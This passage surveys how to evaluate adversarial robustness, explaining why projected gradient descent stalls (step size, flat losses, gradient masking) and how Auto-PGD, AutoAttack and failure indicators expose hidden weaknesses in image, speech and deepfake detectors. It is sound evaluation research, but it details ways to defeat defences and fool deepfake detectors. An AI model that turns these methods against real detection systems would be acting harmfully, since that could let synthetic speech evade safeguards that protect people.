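Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that a network could appear robust to PGD if training placed many of its adversarial examples just inside the edge of the search region. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) later built such networks in *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers, which are programs that try to prove robustness. If a verifier reports a proof where an adversarial example exists, it must have a bug.

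They generated random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers and planted one adversarial example in the search region around each of 260 inputs. Every entry of a planted perturbation was at least 98% of ε in size. They then trained the network to misclassify the planted points and to correctly classify any other points PGD found.

All 260 planted points became real adversarial examples. Zhou and colleagues then attacked the same regions with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. The attacks found no adversarial example for 206 of the 260. Random guessing would almost certainly have failed too. Each entry has to fall in the right 1% of its range to reach the corner containing the planted point, so with 25 entries the corner fills only 10⁻⁵⁰ of the region.

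The networks misclassify these planted examples only narrowly, because training stopped increasing the wrong class's lead once it reached a score of 0.01. When Zhou and colleagues used an ordinary loss, which keeps increasing that lead, at most 1.2 out of ten planted examples stayed hidden on average, compared with 5.8 to 10 in the same settings with the limited lead. Making these networks more confidently wrong therefore also made the planted examples easier to find, which gives some support to the view that isolated peaks with a much higher loss are uncommon.

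Hiding the examples also took unusual training. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses only the newest perturbations, hid none of them in four settings. The method worked only when each update also used perturbations from roughly the last 100 or more passes through the data. So a developer is unlikely to create traps this severe by accident, although nobody deliberately caused the misses that Tjeng and colleagues found.

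SoundnessBench also exposed errors in the verifiers. Two leading ones, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, had wrongly certified some of these networks as robust because of a bug in a shared software library, which its developers then fixed. An annual verification competition has since adopted the benchmark. Every SoundnessBench task in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) has an adversarial example, so a reported proof of robustness probably indicates a bug.

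### Why exact search does not scale

With k units that can switch, the exact method may have to consider up to 2^k combinations. Better software can discard more of them early, but the problem remains NP-complete for ReLU networks.

A benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, shows where the hardness comes from. It encodes 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a ReLU network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden units. One output reaches 1 when the inputs satisfy every clause. The other exceeds 0 if any input is not exactly 0 or 1, which rules out in-between values.

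The inputs range from 0 to 1, so the search region is an L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5. Finding a point in that ball with the required outputs is the same as satisfying the formula. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The verification problem is also in NP itself, because checking a proposed solution takes only one run of the network.

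NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real networks are far easier to verify. The certified network at ε = 0.1 had 4,804 ReLU units, but on average only 121 of them could switch between on and off. The solver needed no branching for more than 95% of images, and the mean time was 3.5 seconds per image. When Tjeng and colleagues trained the same architecture against PGD instead, 546 units could switch and the mean time rose to 136 seconds. For that network, they could only bound the worst-case error between 4.21% and 7.21%.

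Verifiers have improved much since then, but they still run out of time on modest networks. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, on six image classifiers with certified training. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it left 2,994 of 60,000 cases (5%) undecided, and on one network it left 14% undecided. The undecided cases alone took about 35 days of computing time.

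### What carries over to audio

PGD may succeed so often on an undefended audio model that it can miss few adversarial examples, as on the speaker network of Joshi and colleagues at ε = 0.01. When full PGD runs failed in the targeted attacks by Xie and colleagues, PGD could have missed an adversarial example, or the search region could have contained none. This uncertainty is larger for defended models, small perturbation budgets and exact target transcripts, because PGD fails more often in those cases.

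The exact method of Tjeng and colleagues can't settle such cases for a recogniser like Whisper, because it requires piecewise-linear layers. Whisper takes the logarithm of a spectrum and uses softmax in its attention layers. Newer verifiers can bound operations like these, but input size remains a problem. An MNIST image has 784 inputs and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, while three seconds of speech has 48,000.

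The available audio experiments give no comparable miss rate. Carlini and Wagner plotted DeepSpeech's loss along only two straight lines from the original recording. Liu and colleagues used five restarts against spoofing detectors, but five restarts would still miss about a third of the time if p were 0.2. The 11% to 43% figures from digit classifiers can't be assumed to hold for speech recognisers. It isn't clear whether the true figure would be higher or lower, because more inputs give an attack more ways to raise the loss, but a transcript depends on many outputs at once.

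Mądry and colleagues' experiment could feasibly be repeated on audio. At the speeds Xie and colleagues measured for full PGD runs, 100,000 restarts would take between 38 hours and five days per recording, or less if the attacker processed many starting points in parallel. The results would show how much the final loss varies between restarts, but they couldn't rule out an adversarial example with a very small basin.

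## The settings that make PGD stall and how to correct them

Many PGD stalls happen because the steps are the wrong size, the loss has gone flat, or the gradient does not match the model's behavior. All of these problems inflate measured robust accuracy, and a tester can correct most of them. However, no setting makes PGD find every adversarial example in a narrow basin.

### Steps too small to use the budget

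Each PGD step moves a sample by at most α, so K steps move it at most Kα from its starting point. With ten steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, the sample can move at most 0.1, a third of the budget, so the attack covers a much smaller region than the tester reports.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that ten-step PGD did less damage than FGSM to a small neural network that labels network traffic as benign or malicious, the reverse of the usual order. They then repeated PGD with five step sizes and averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30.

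| Attack | Step size | Reach of all steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | ε | 71.3% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.10 | 76.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.02 | 0.20 | 72.4% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.50 | 67.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.10 | 1.00 | 67.4% |

With the smallest step size, PGD barely lowered the network's accuracy from the 77.4% it had without an attack. PGD overtook FGSM only at α = 0.05, the first step size in the table large enough to let PGD cover the largest perturbation budget.

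Rajhans and Khawarev explain the result differently. They argue that at small budgets ten steps overshoot the region and clipping then keeps the attack from reaching the edge. But clipping an overshoot leaves the feature exactly on the edge. They also treat ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to 0.30 instead of 0.10, which hides the real shortfall. They call the effect specific to rescaled tabular data, but the arithmetic is the same for a waveform.

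In audio tests, a tester can easily make PGD stall by raising ε without raising α. Suppose that α = 0.000025 works well with 100 steps at ε = 0.001. At ε = 0.02, those 100 steps can move each audio sample by at most 0.0025, an eighth of the budget. The symptoms include robust accuracy that stops falling as ε grows and a largest entry of δ that stays well below ε.

Rajhans and Khawarev recommend α = ε/K, which makes the reach exactly ε, so a single step in the wrong direction keeps a sample that starts at 0 from reaching ε. With ten steps, nine forward and one back leave it at 0.8ε. The rule works even worse with a random start, because a sample that starts at −ε needs a reach of 2ε to get to +ε. If samples start evenly spread between −ε and ε and every step moves them upwards, they end at 0.75ε on average with a reach of ε. The 2019 spoofing experiments used ten steps of ε/10 with random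 restarts, so they may have understated the damage PGD can do.

Newer tests give PGD a longer reach. Prescott and colleagues used 100 steps of ε/40 on speech recognisers, a reach of 2.5ε. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how PGD moves through the search region around an image, used 20 steps of ε/4, a reach of 5ε. It describes this step size as common practice.

### A deepfake detector that looked robust at some step sizes

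Step size also affected how often PGD fooled detectors of synthetic speech. In *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained four detectors on the ASVspoof 2019 dataset and attacked 100 fake recordings from each of three datasets. On the ASVspoof fakes, PGD's success rate ranged from about 60% to 100%, depending on the step size. On the other two datasets, it was close to 100% at almost every step size.

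With a poor step size, a tester could have concluded that 40% of the ASVspoof fakes resist attack. With only 100 recordings, chance could shift a 60% success rate by about ten percentage points either way, far less than the observed range. The detectors were harder to fool on this dataset because they had trained on fakes from the same speech generators. A badly tuned attack seems to harm an evaluation most when the model has some real resistance, since almost any setting works on an easy target.

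Liu, Chen and colleagues use the name PGD for a method that multiplies α by the raw gradient instead of its sign. Each sample then moves by α times its own gradient entry at each step, so Kα no longer limits its movement. The right α depends on the size of the gradient, which can differ between models and recordings. The team also ran the signed version and found a similar pattern.

Larger steps lowered an automatic score of audio quality, while changing ε within the tested range hardly affected it. This suggests that most samples never reached the ε limit and that the step size determined how loud the perturbation became. The attack also stopped as soon as the detector accepted the fake, so many perturbations stayed small.

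### Steps that are too large

A sign step has the same length no matter how close the search is to a peak. Suppose the loss for one sample peaks at δ = 0.003 and the attack starts at 0 with α = 0.002. It moves to 0.002, overshoots to 0.004, returns to 0.002 and repeats, so it never gets closer than 0.001 to the peak. A smaller α would bring it closer. In a real attack, thousands of samples may do this at once, and each sample's movement changes the gradients of the others.

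*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett et al., 2025) found that PGD with a fixed step size often ends in a cycle on robust image classifiers. All the observed cycles lay on the boundary of the L∞ ball. The gradient points toward a peak in the loss outside the ball, projection brings each step back, and the search jumps between two boundary points on either side of the best one.

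In one example, the cosine similarity between the signs of successive gradients settled near 0.7. For two lists of +1s and −1s, this means that about 15% of the entries differ. So about that share of the pixel values kept changing direction, while the gradient pushed the rest the same way at every step.

If the model and step size are fixed, PGD enters a cycle once a perturbation repeats. Doldo and colleagues therefore store a short code for every perturbation and stop the run at the first repeat. This gives exactly the same robust accuracy as the full run, and it cut computation by up to 96%. Stopping early finds no new adversarial examples, so a tester who sees a cycle should use the saved time to try something that breaks it, such as smaller steps or a restart.

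Random step sizes also break cycles. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) draws a separate step size for each entry of the perturbation, at random between 0 and 2α. On an image classifier trained to resist PGD, 20 ordinary steps reduced accuracy to 47.04%, while 20 random steps reduced it to 45.92%. With 100 steps, ordinary PGD reached 45.29% and the random version 45.20%. Ten restarts of 20-step PGD reached 45.21%, about the same as 100 random steps but with twice the computation.

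These results also show that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Increasing the number of ordinary steps from 20 to 100 lowered the measured accuracy by less than two percentage points. Doldo and colleagues report a median of three steps to fool an undefended image classifier at α = ε/4, but some images on defended models took thousands. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut a standard test from 100 steps to 40 and left out one of its attacks, and the two changes together raised accuracies by about 0.5%. Short runs are enough for most inputs, but the inputs that need long runs may determine the result for a defended model.

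### A loss with no slope left

PGD can also stall with a good step size if the loss is flat. A classifier gives each class i a score zᵢ, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_C))

C is the number of classes. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its derivative with respect to z_y is p_y − 1, and its derivative with respect to any other logit zᵢ is pᵢ. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the input:

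∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + the sum of pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ over all wrong classes i

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so every term of the gradient shrinks to zero as p_y approaches 1. In exact arithmetic this would not affect an attack that uses only the gradient's signs, but computers round very small terms to zero. With two classes and a lead of 20 for the correct logit, the wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Single-precision arithmetic then stores p_y as exactly 1, and the first term, which is proportional to 1 − p_y, disappears. When the lead passes roughly 90, the wrong class's probability also rounds to zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero, and PGD stops moving. With half precision, both terms disappear at much smaller leads.

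Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that the scale of a classifier's logits can make PGD stall. They divided the logits of a published image classifier by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on each version. All four versions gave the same answers, because dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change which one is largest. With the original logits, nearly every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made the measured robust accuracy much more realistic.

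The same classifier was correct on 81.30% of images without an attack. An attack using cross-entropy reduced this only to 79.67%, while one using a different loss reduced it to 41.16%. The symptom is many exact zeros in the gradient at the first step, which is easy to check.

A simple correction is the margin loss:

margin = (highest wrong logit) − z_y

The margin loss is positive exactly when the model makes a mistake. Its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients, with no factor that shrinks as the model grows more confident. But multiplying a model's logits by a thousand also multiplies its margin by a thousand, so an extreme scale could in principle still cause numerical trouble.

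Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If the logits are 10, 7 and 4 and the first class is correct, the margin is −3 and the DLR is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes the margin to −300 but leaves the DLR at −0.5. The targeted version of the DLR replaces the highest wrong logit with z_t, the logit of the target class t, and replaces the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest.

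In Croce and Hein's tests, attacks using the margin loss left the same model with up to 21% more robust accuracy than attacks using DLR, and never more than 5% less. DLR needs at least three classes, so the margin loss is the natural choice for a spoofing detector with only two outputs.

### When the output is a transcript

A speech recogniser makes many decisions per recording, so a tester has to combine their losses. Whisper outputs one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, and each token depends on the earlier ones. Prescott and colleagues attacked it with teacher-forced cross-entropy, which means they gave the model the correct earlier tokens when computing each new token's loss.

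Cross-entropy loss can rise without adding any word errors. Suppose the attack has lowered the probability of the correct token to 0.01 at one position, while at another it is still 0.99. The gradient with respect to the correct token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, so it is 0.99 at the position that is already wrong and 0.01 at the one that is still right. PGD then mostly lowers the probability at the first position, where a further drop adds no word errors.

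One correction is to compute the margin for each token and cap it at zero, so that tokens the model already gets wrong drop out of the gradient. A targeted attack can instead drop the tokens that already match the target. The loss also doesn't account for the fact that Whisper reads its own earlier output in normal use, so one wrong token can change everything after it. A tester should therefore run the recogniser normally and count word errors rather than judge an attack by its loss.

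For wav2vec 2.0, Prescott and colleagues used the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. This recogniser gives character probabilities for each short time frame, and many frame-by-frame character sequences spell the same transcript. CTC adds up the probabilities of all those sequences and takes the negative logarithm. A margin between whole transcripts would need the most probable wrong transcript, and DLR would also need the third most probable transcript. Finding them requires searching a huge number of candidates, so the classifier formulas cannot be applied directly.

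The choice of loss also complicates comparisons between recognisers. At ε = 0.02, PGD raised the word error rate to 95.52% on Whisper but only 34.12% on wav2vec 2.0. The experiment does not show whether this gap arises because wav2vec 2.0 is more robust or because CTC is a less effective loss for the attack.

### Gradient masking

Rounded-off cross-entropy is one form of gradient masking. Other forms come from the model or from a defence in front of it.

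A non-differentiable step can make PGD stall. A neural audio codec, for example, turns sound into lists of numbers and replaces each list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The common remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real codec forwards but substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient, often one that returns its input unchanged.

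The substitute can itself be poor. This is why Whisper behind a codec looked so robust in the first attack by Prescott and colleagues, where the loss hardly changed even with large budgets. Their stronger attack used a soft codebook, which averages all entries instead of picking the nearest one. The weights are proportional to exp(−distance²/τ), where τ controls how sharply they favour the nearest entry.

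For example, if the two entries are 0 and 1 and the input is 0.3, the real codec outputs 0, with a slope of 0. With τ = 1, the soft version outputs 0.40, with a slope of 0.48. With τ = 0.1, it outputs 0.018, much closer to the real codec's output, and still has a slope of 0.35. Prescott and colleagues lowered τ gradually from 1 to 0.1 during the attack, then tested the perturbation on the real codec. They used the same schedule for every codec, so a better-tuned attack might do even more damage.

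Extra steps do not help on a surface that is truly flat. Rajhans and Khawarev found this with XGBoost, a model built from decision trees whose output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. An attack that estimated the slope from small input changes left the model with an average accuracy of 98.0% on phishing data, and ten times as many steps did not help. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradient, reduced the accuracy to 36.2%.

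Some defences add noise or transform the input at random, so each PGD step uses the gradient of a slightly different model. Expectation over transformation (EOT) corrects this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step, which cuts the noise by a factor of about 4.5 but takes 20 times the computation. On one randomised image defence with a published robust accuracy of 40.8%, their attack reduced accuracy to 21.5% with cross-entropy loss and 24.3% with DLR loss. Cross-entropy was more effective because it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the first mistake, so the mistake is more likely to persist on the next random draw.

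**Vanishing and exploding gradients.** Long chains of operations multiply many slopes together. A hundred factors of 0.9 give 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 give almost 14,000. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) derives what a weak gradient costs. If a PGD step has Euclidean length α, it raises the loss by at most

α · ‖g‖ + (M/2) · α²

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and M limits the curvature. With ‖g‖ = 0.001, α = 0.1 and negligible curvature, raising the loss by 1 takes at least 10,000 steps.

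Exploding gradients, which occur in the speech denoiser Full-SubNet+, make PGD's step directions erratic and can overflow to infinity, which makes their sign meaningless. The usual remedy for both problems is to rewrite the chain in an equivalent form with stable gradients, or to use a smoother approximation only when computing the gradient. If neither works, the tester needs a gradient-free attack.

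### How Auto-PGD chooses its own steps

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the tester chooses only the loss and the number of steps. It works as follows in an L∞ ball:

1. The step size η starts at 2ε. From anywhere in the ball, a sign step of this length takes every sample with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its range.
2. Each update first computes an ordinary PGD step from δₖ, giving a point z. It then adds momentum, a share of the previous movement: δₖ₊₁ = Π(δₖ + 0.75(z − δₖ) + 0.25(δₖ − δₖ₋₁)).
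3. The attack keeps a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At fixed checkpoints, it decides whether to halve η. With 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
5. It halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves η if the last checkpoint left the step size alone and the highest loss has not improved since.
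6. After halving, the search restarts from the best point on record.

The large early steps explore the region, and the later ones refine the best point found. Momentum makes reversals smaller. If a sample has just moved from 0.004 to 0.008 and the new PGD step would take it back to 0.006, the update gives 0.008 − 0.0015 + 0.001 = 0.0075, so the sample moves back by 0.0005 instead of 0.002.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 image classifiers. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. The table shows average robust accuracy, where lower means a stronger attack. "Best PGD version" is the one that won most often, which for all three losses was ε/4 with momentum.

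| Loss | Best PGD version | Auto-PGD | Models where Auto-PGD beat all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Beating all six is a demanding test, because PGD can use a different step size for each model. The loss still mattered more than the step rule. Switching from PGD to Auto-PGD gained 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points, while switching Auto-PGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR gained about 5.5.

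Auto-PGD did worse than PGD mainly on models where PGD worked best with the extreme step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein attribute this to gradient masking. When gradients are unreliable, a search that keeps jumping across the whole region works like a random search with some guidance from the gradients, and Auto-PGD stops making those jumps as it halves its step size. One classifier with a discontinuous output had a robust accuracy of 32.34% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and 20.44% under Square Attack. For this reason, Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD with Square Attack and a third method that looks for the smallest successful perturbation.

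### What newer attacks change

Those results are from 2020, and the advantage of adaptive steps looks smaller on newer models. Doldo and colleagues report that Auto-PGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step, and sometimes does worse. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested 29 of the most robust public image classifiers. Their figures imply that replacing PGD with Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average when both attacks used cross-entropy loss.

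Replacing the loss in ordinary PGD with the probability margin, which is the highest wrong-class probability minus the true-class probability p_y, lowered robust accuracy by 2.6 points on average and by 8.35 points on one model. This loss beat cross-entropy, DLR and the ordinary margin on all 29 classifiers. Its gradient equals p_y times the cross-entropy gradient, plus a term that pulls towards the leading wrong class. That gradient could still vanish on an extremely confident model, so checking for zero gradients is still necessary.

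Their full attack also shrinks its steps from 2ε towards zero along a cosine curve, without checkpoints. It came within 0.4 percentage points of AutoAttack on all 29 models in about 3% of the running time.

In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) replace the sign function. They point out that sign steps may fail to converge even on convex problems, which have no poor local optima. Their attack scales each entry of the step by a running average of its past momentum, and they prove that it converges on such problems. The proof does not extend to a neural network's loss, and their experiments mainly concern transfer, so the method is not yet an obvious replacement for PGD in white-box tests.

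These comparisons all use images. In their 2026 speech tests, Prescott and colleagues still used a fixed step size without momentum or restarts. Auto-PGD's step rule should work unchanged on a speech recogniser's loss. However, a tester should also transcribe the audio at each checkpoint and keep both the perturbation that causes the most word errors and the one with the highest loss.

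## How to tell a stalled attack from a robust model

A stalled PGD run and a robust model both end with the correct answer, so the final robust accuracy can't distinguish them, but the path the attack took often can. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) defines six indicators, each of which detects one known way for a gradient attack to fail. The order of checking them matters because one failure can hide another. Cross-checks follow the six indicators and compare the attack with other attacks on the same recordings.

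### Before the attack: is the gradient usable?

The tester can check two indicators with only about ten recordings. If either indicator is positive for even one recording, the tester should fix the attack before running it on the full test set.

The indicator for unavailable gradients fires if every entry of ∇ₓL is zero or the software can't compute the gradient. The usual remedies are to use the margin loss if the softmax is saturated and to replace a non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation.

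The indicator for unstable predictions measures how much the loss changes when the input barely does. The tester draws random points very close to the recording x and computes

V = min(1, average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|)

where L₀ is the loss at x and Lᵢ is the loss at the i-th random point. Pintor and colleagues drew 100 points within a radius of 0.001 and counted V ≥ 10% as a failure. V averaged 0.41 and 1.00 on two defences with noisy or random outputs, but no more than about 0.03 on seven other models. Any threshold between 10% and 30% would have separated the two groups. A high V means that the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss one step away, and the remedy is to average gradients over many random draws.

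V can also be high for the harmless reason that the model is very confident. The cross-entropy loss at x may then be almost zero, so dividing by it turns a tiny change into a large percentage. Recomputing V with the margin loss should show whether this has happened.

### After the attack: did the search finish, and on the right model?

In a silent success, the attack finds an adversarial example but returns a different point. Pintor and colleagues found this bug in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, which all returned the last point even if an earlier one had fooled the model. To fix it, a tester can check the model's output at every step and save any point that fools the model.

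Incomplete optimisation means that the loss was still improving when the steps ran out. Let Bₖ be the best loss found in the first k steps of a run of n steps. The indicator is

D = |Bₙ − Bₙ₋₁₀| / (largest B − smallest B)

and it fires at D ≥ 1%. If the best loss improved by 5.0 over the whole run and by 0.6 in the last ten steps, D is 12%, so the attack needs more steps or larger ones.

D can mislead in two cases. In a run of only ten steps, the last ten steps are the whole run, so D is 100% whenever the loss improves at all. A run that never moves has D = 0 and looks as if it has converged. Pintor and colleagues measured D = 0 on a classifier whose gradients had vanished, so the gradient check has to come first.

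Transfer failure means that the perturbation fools the model it was computed on but not the one under test. It happens when a tester attacks a simplified copy, such as a speech recogniser without the denoiser that normally runs in front of it. The attack then has to include every component of the tested system, with approximations where needed.

### Removing the budget

If the attack still fails, the tester reruns it on about ten recordings without the limit ε, requiring only that samples stay between −1 and 1. The indicator fires if this unbounded attack fails on any of them.

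The clearest sign of a bad local optimum is an attack that fails even without a perturbation budget. An attack with a budget may fail because the region it searches contains no adversarial examples. Removing the budget expands that region to every possible recording of the same length, including recordings of people saying other words. Unless the model gives the same answer to everything, the region must contain an adversarial example that the search failed to find. The same reasoning applies to a target transcript if the model produces that transcript for at least one recording of the same length.

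Too few steps can also make an unbounded attack fail. One defence that Pintor and colleagues studied was originally tested with ten PGD steps of 0.003, which can't move a pixel by more than 0.03 even without a budget. The unbounded attack failed on three of ten images. With 100 steps, the bounded attack reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 0%. A tester should therefore make sure the unbounded attack can move far enough before concluding that it is stuck in a local optimum. If it still fails, the usual remedy is a different loss, and choosing one takes judgement.

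The success of an unbounded attack is much weaker evidence than its failure. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined an image classifier on which an unbounded attack could give a blank image the features of a cat, which suggested that the gradients were useful. But gradient masking had hidden most of the adversarial examples within the budget, and a better attack reduced robust accuracy from about 62% to 11%.

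### Seven defences and one keyword spotter

Pintor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven published defences, using 100 test images for each. The table shows each defence's robust accuracy before and after they fixed the attack, and which indicators the original evaluation triggered.

| Defence | Indicators that fired | Original | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation that saturates the softmax | Unavailable gradients, unbounded failure | 95% | 1% |
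| Layers that keep only their largest outputs | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unbounded failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Incomplete optimisation, unbounded failure | 48% | 0% |
| Detector based on nearby predictions | Incomplete optimisation, unbounded failure | 77% | 1% |
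| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Extra class for suspicious inputs | Incomplete optimisation, unbounded failure | 75% | 3% |

No indicator fired on two comparison models, an undefended classifier with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%. This is good evidence that the indicators detect familiar mistakes, but weaker evidence that they detect new ones, because the team deliberately chose defences whose evaluations were mostly already known to be flawed.

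Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six newer robust classifiers. The unbounded attack failed on at least two of ten images for each classifier, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. "Unconfirmed" seems fairer, because the indicator shows that the search can fail on a model, but not how many adversarial examples it missed within the budget. On one of the six, Auto-PGD left a robust accuracy of 55% to 59% on 100 images, and the larger set of attacks that Croce and Hein ran on the full test set left 59.53%.

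Their audio experiment used a convolutional network that recognises four spoken words, "up", "down", "left" and "right", from spectrograms. The network classified 99% of test recordings correctly. PGD ran for 200 steps of size 5 in an L2 ball of radius 50 around the spectrogram. They then rebuilt a waveform with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which estimates the phase missing from a spectrogram, and passed that waveform through the network again. Robust accuracy was 0%, and no indicator fired.

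The formulas therefore work on audio without changes. But this attack succeeded on every recording, so there were no failures for the indicators to detect. The experiment shows that the indicators can avoid false alarms on a sound audio evaluation, but it doesn't test whether they detect a flawed one.

### Comparing the attack with itself

An attack's success rate should not fall as ε grows. Every perturbation allowed at ε = 0.001 is also allowed at ε = 0.002, so if robust accuracy rises from 50% to 55% between those budgets, the larger search has missed adversarial examples that the smaller one found. Starting the larger search from the smaller one's results prevents this. Robust accuracy should also fall to about zero once ε is very large.

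Extra steps and restarts should eventually stop changing the result, although a steady result proves little by itself.

Gradient masking has five well-known warning signs: one-step attacks beat iterated ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, unbounded attacks fail, random sampling finds adversarial examples, and a larger ε does not make attacks more successful. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside an image classifier and masks its gradients without showing any of these signs. At ε = 4/255, one version appeared to raise accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When PGD averaged 25 gradients per step, accuracy was 44.50%, lower than without the defence. Testers should therefore average gradients on any model with random parts, even if it passes every other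 check.

A more active check is to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* describes how to do this for each test input:

1. Keep every layer of the model except the last.
2. Draw random points well inside the search region and a few on its boundary.
3. Train a new last layer to give the inner points one label and the boundary points another. Skip the input if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
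4. Run the original attack on this modified model. Each boundary point is an adversarial example, so a good attack should succeed.
5. Try the same number of random points. If they succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy.

Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed this test at a pass mark of 95%. One attack found only 4% of the planted examples because its code let some of the model's internal statistics change while it ran. With that fixed and the number of steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack found 100% of them and cut the real model's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The method should also work on a keyword spotter, which usually ends in a simple linear layer. A speech recogniser that outputs whole transcripts would need a different version.

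The test can miss mistakes in how a tester uses an attack. One evaluation passed it with a perfect score even though its attack used the label the model predicted instead of the correct one. If the model already gets a recording wrong, such an attack can correct the error.

### AutoAttack and the gradient-free check

A search that ignores gradients should not beat one that uses them. AutoAttack, the ensemble designed by Croce and Hein, builds this comparison into a standard test. It has four parts:

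- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps without restarts.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation by approximating the boundary between two classes as flat, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, with 5,000 queries to the model.

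An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 image models from 35 papers, using the same settings for each. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one of the 49 models without random parts, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. For models with random parts, it was more than 10 points lower in seven of nine tests.

Three CIFAR-10 classifiers show why one attack isn't enough. The figures are robust accuracies.

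| Classifier | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| B | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| C | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

If a gradient-free search beats a gradient attack, that is strong evidence that the gradient attack has stalled. On classifier A, for example, Square Attack beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy by more than 50 points. A loss is little evidence either way, because random search is inefficient. On classifier B, Square Attack did worse than the same Auto-PGD attack, even though Auto-PGD had missed adversarial examples for 22% of the images.

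Square Attack also beat the three white-box attacks on eight of nine handwritten-digit classifiers. One of the eight was a model that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD. Its accuracy was 90.57% under both versions of Auto-PGD and 88.56% under Square Attack. So even a carefully trained model with no obvious masking can narrowly fail the check.

AutoAttack can stall too. It left the classifier that Zhang and colleagues examined with 61.8% robust accuracy, while plain PGD with 500 steps left it with 54.0%. Computing the perturbations on a copy of the model that combined its layers' predictions more simply reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging gradients reduced it further to 27.5%, and changing the loss and the number of steps brought it to 11.3%. All of these techniques already existed, but AutoAttack couldn't select them for this model.

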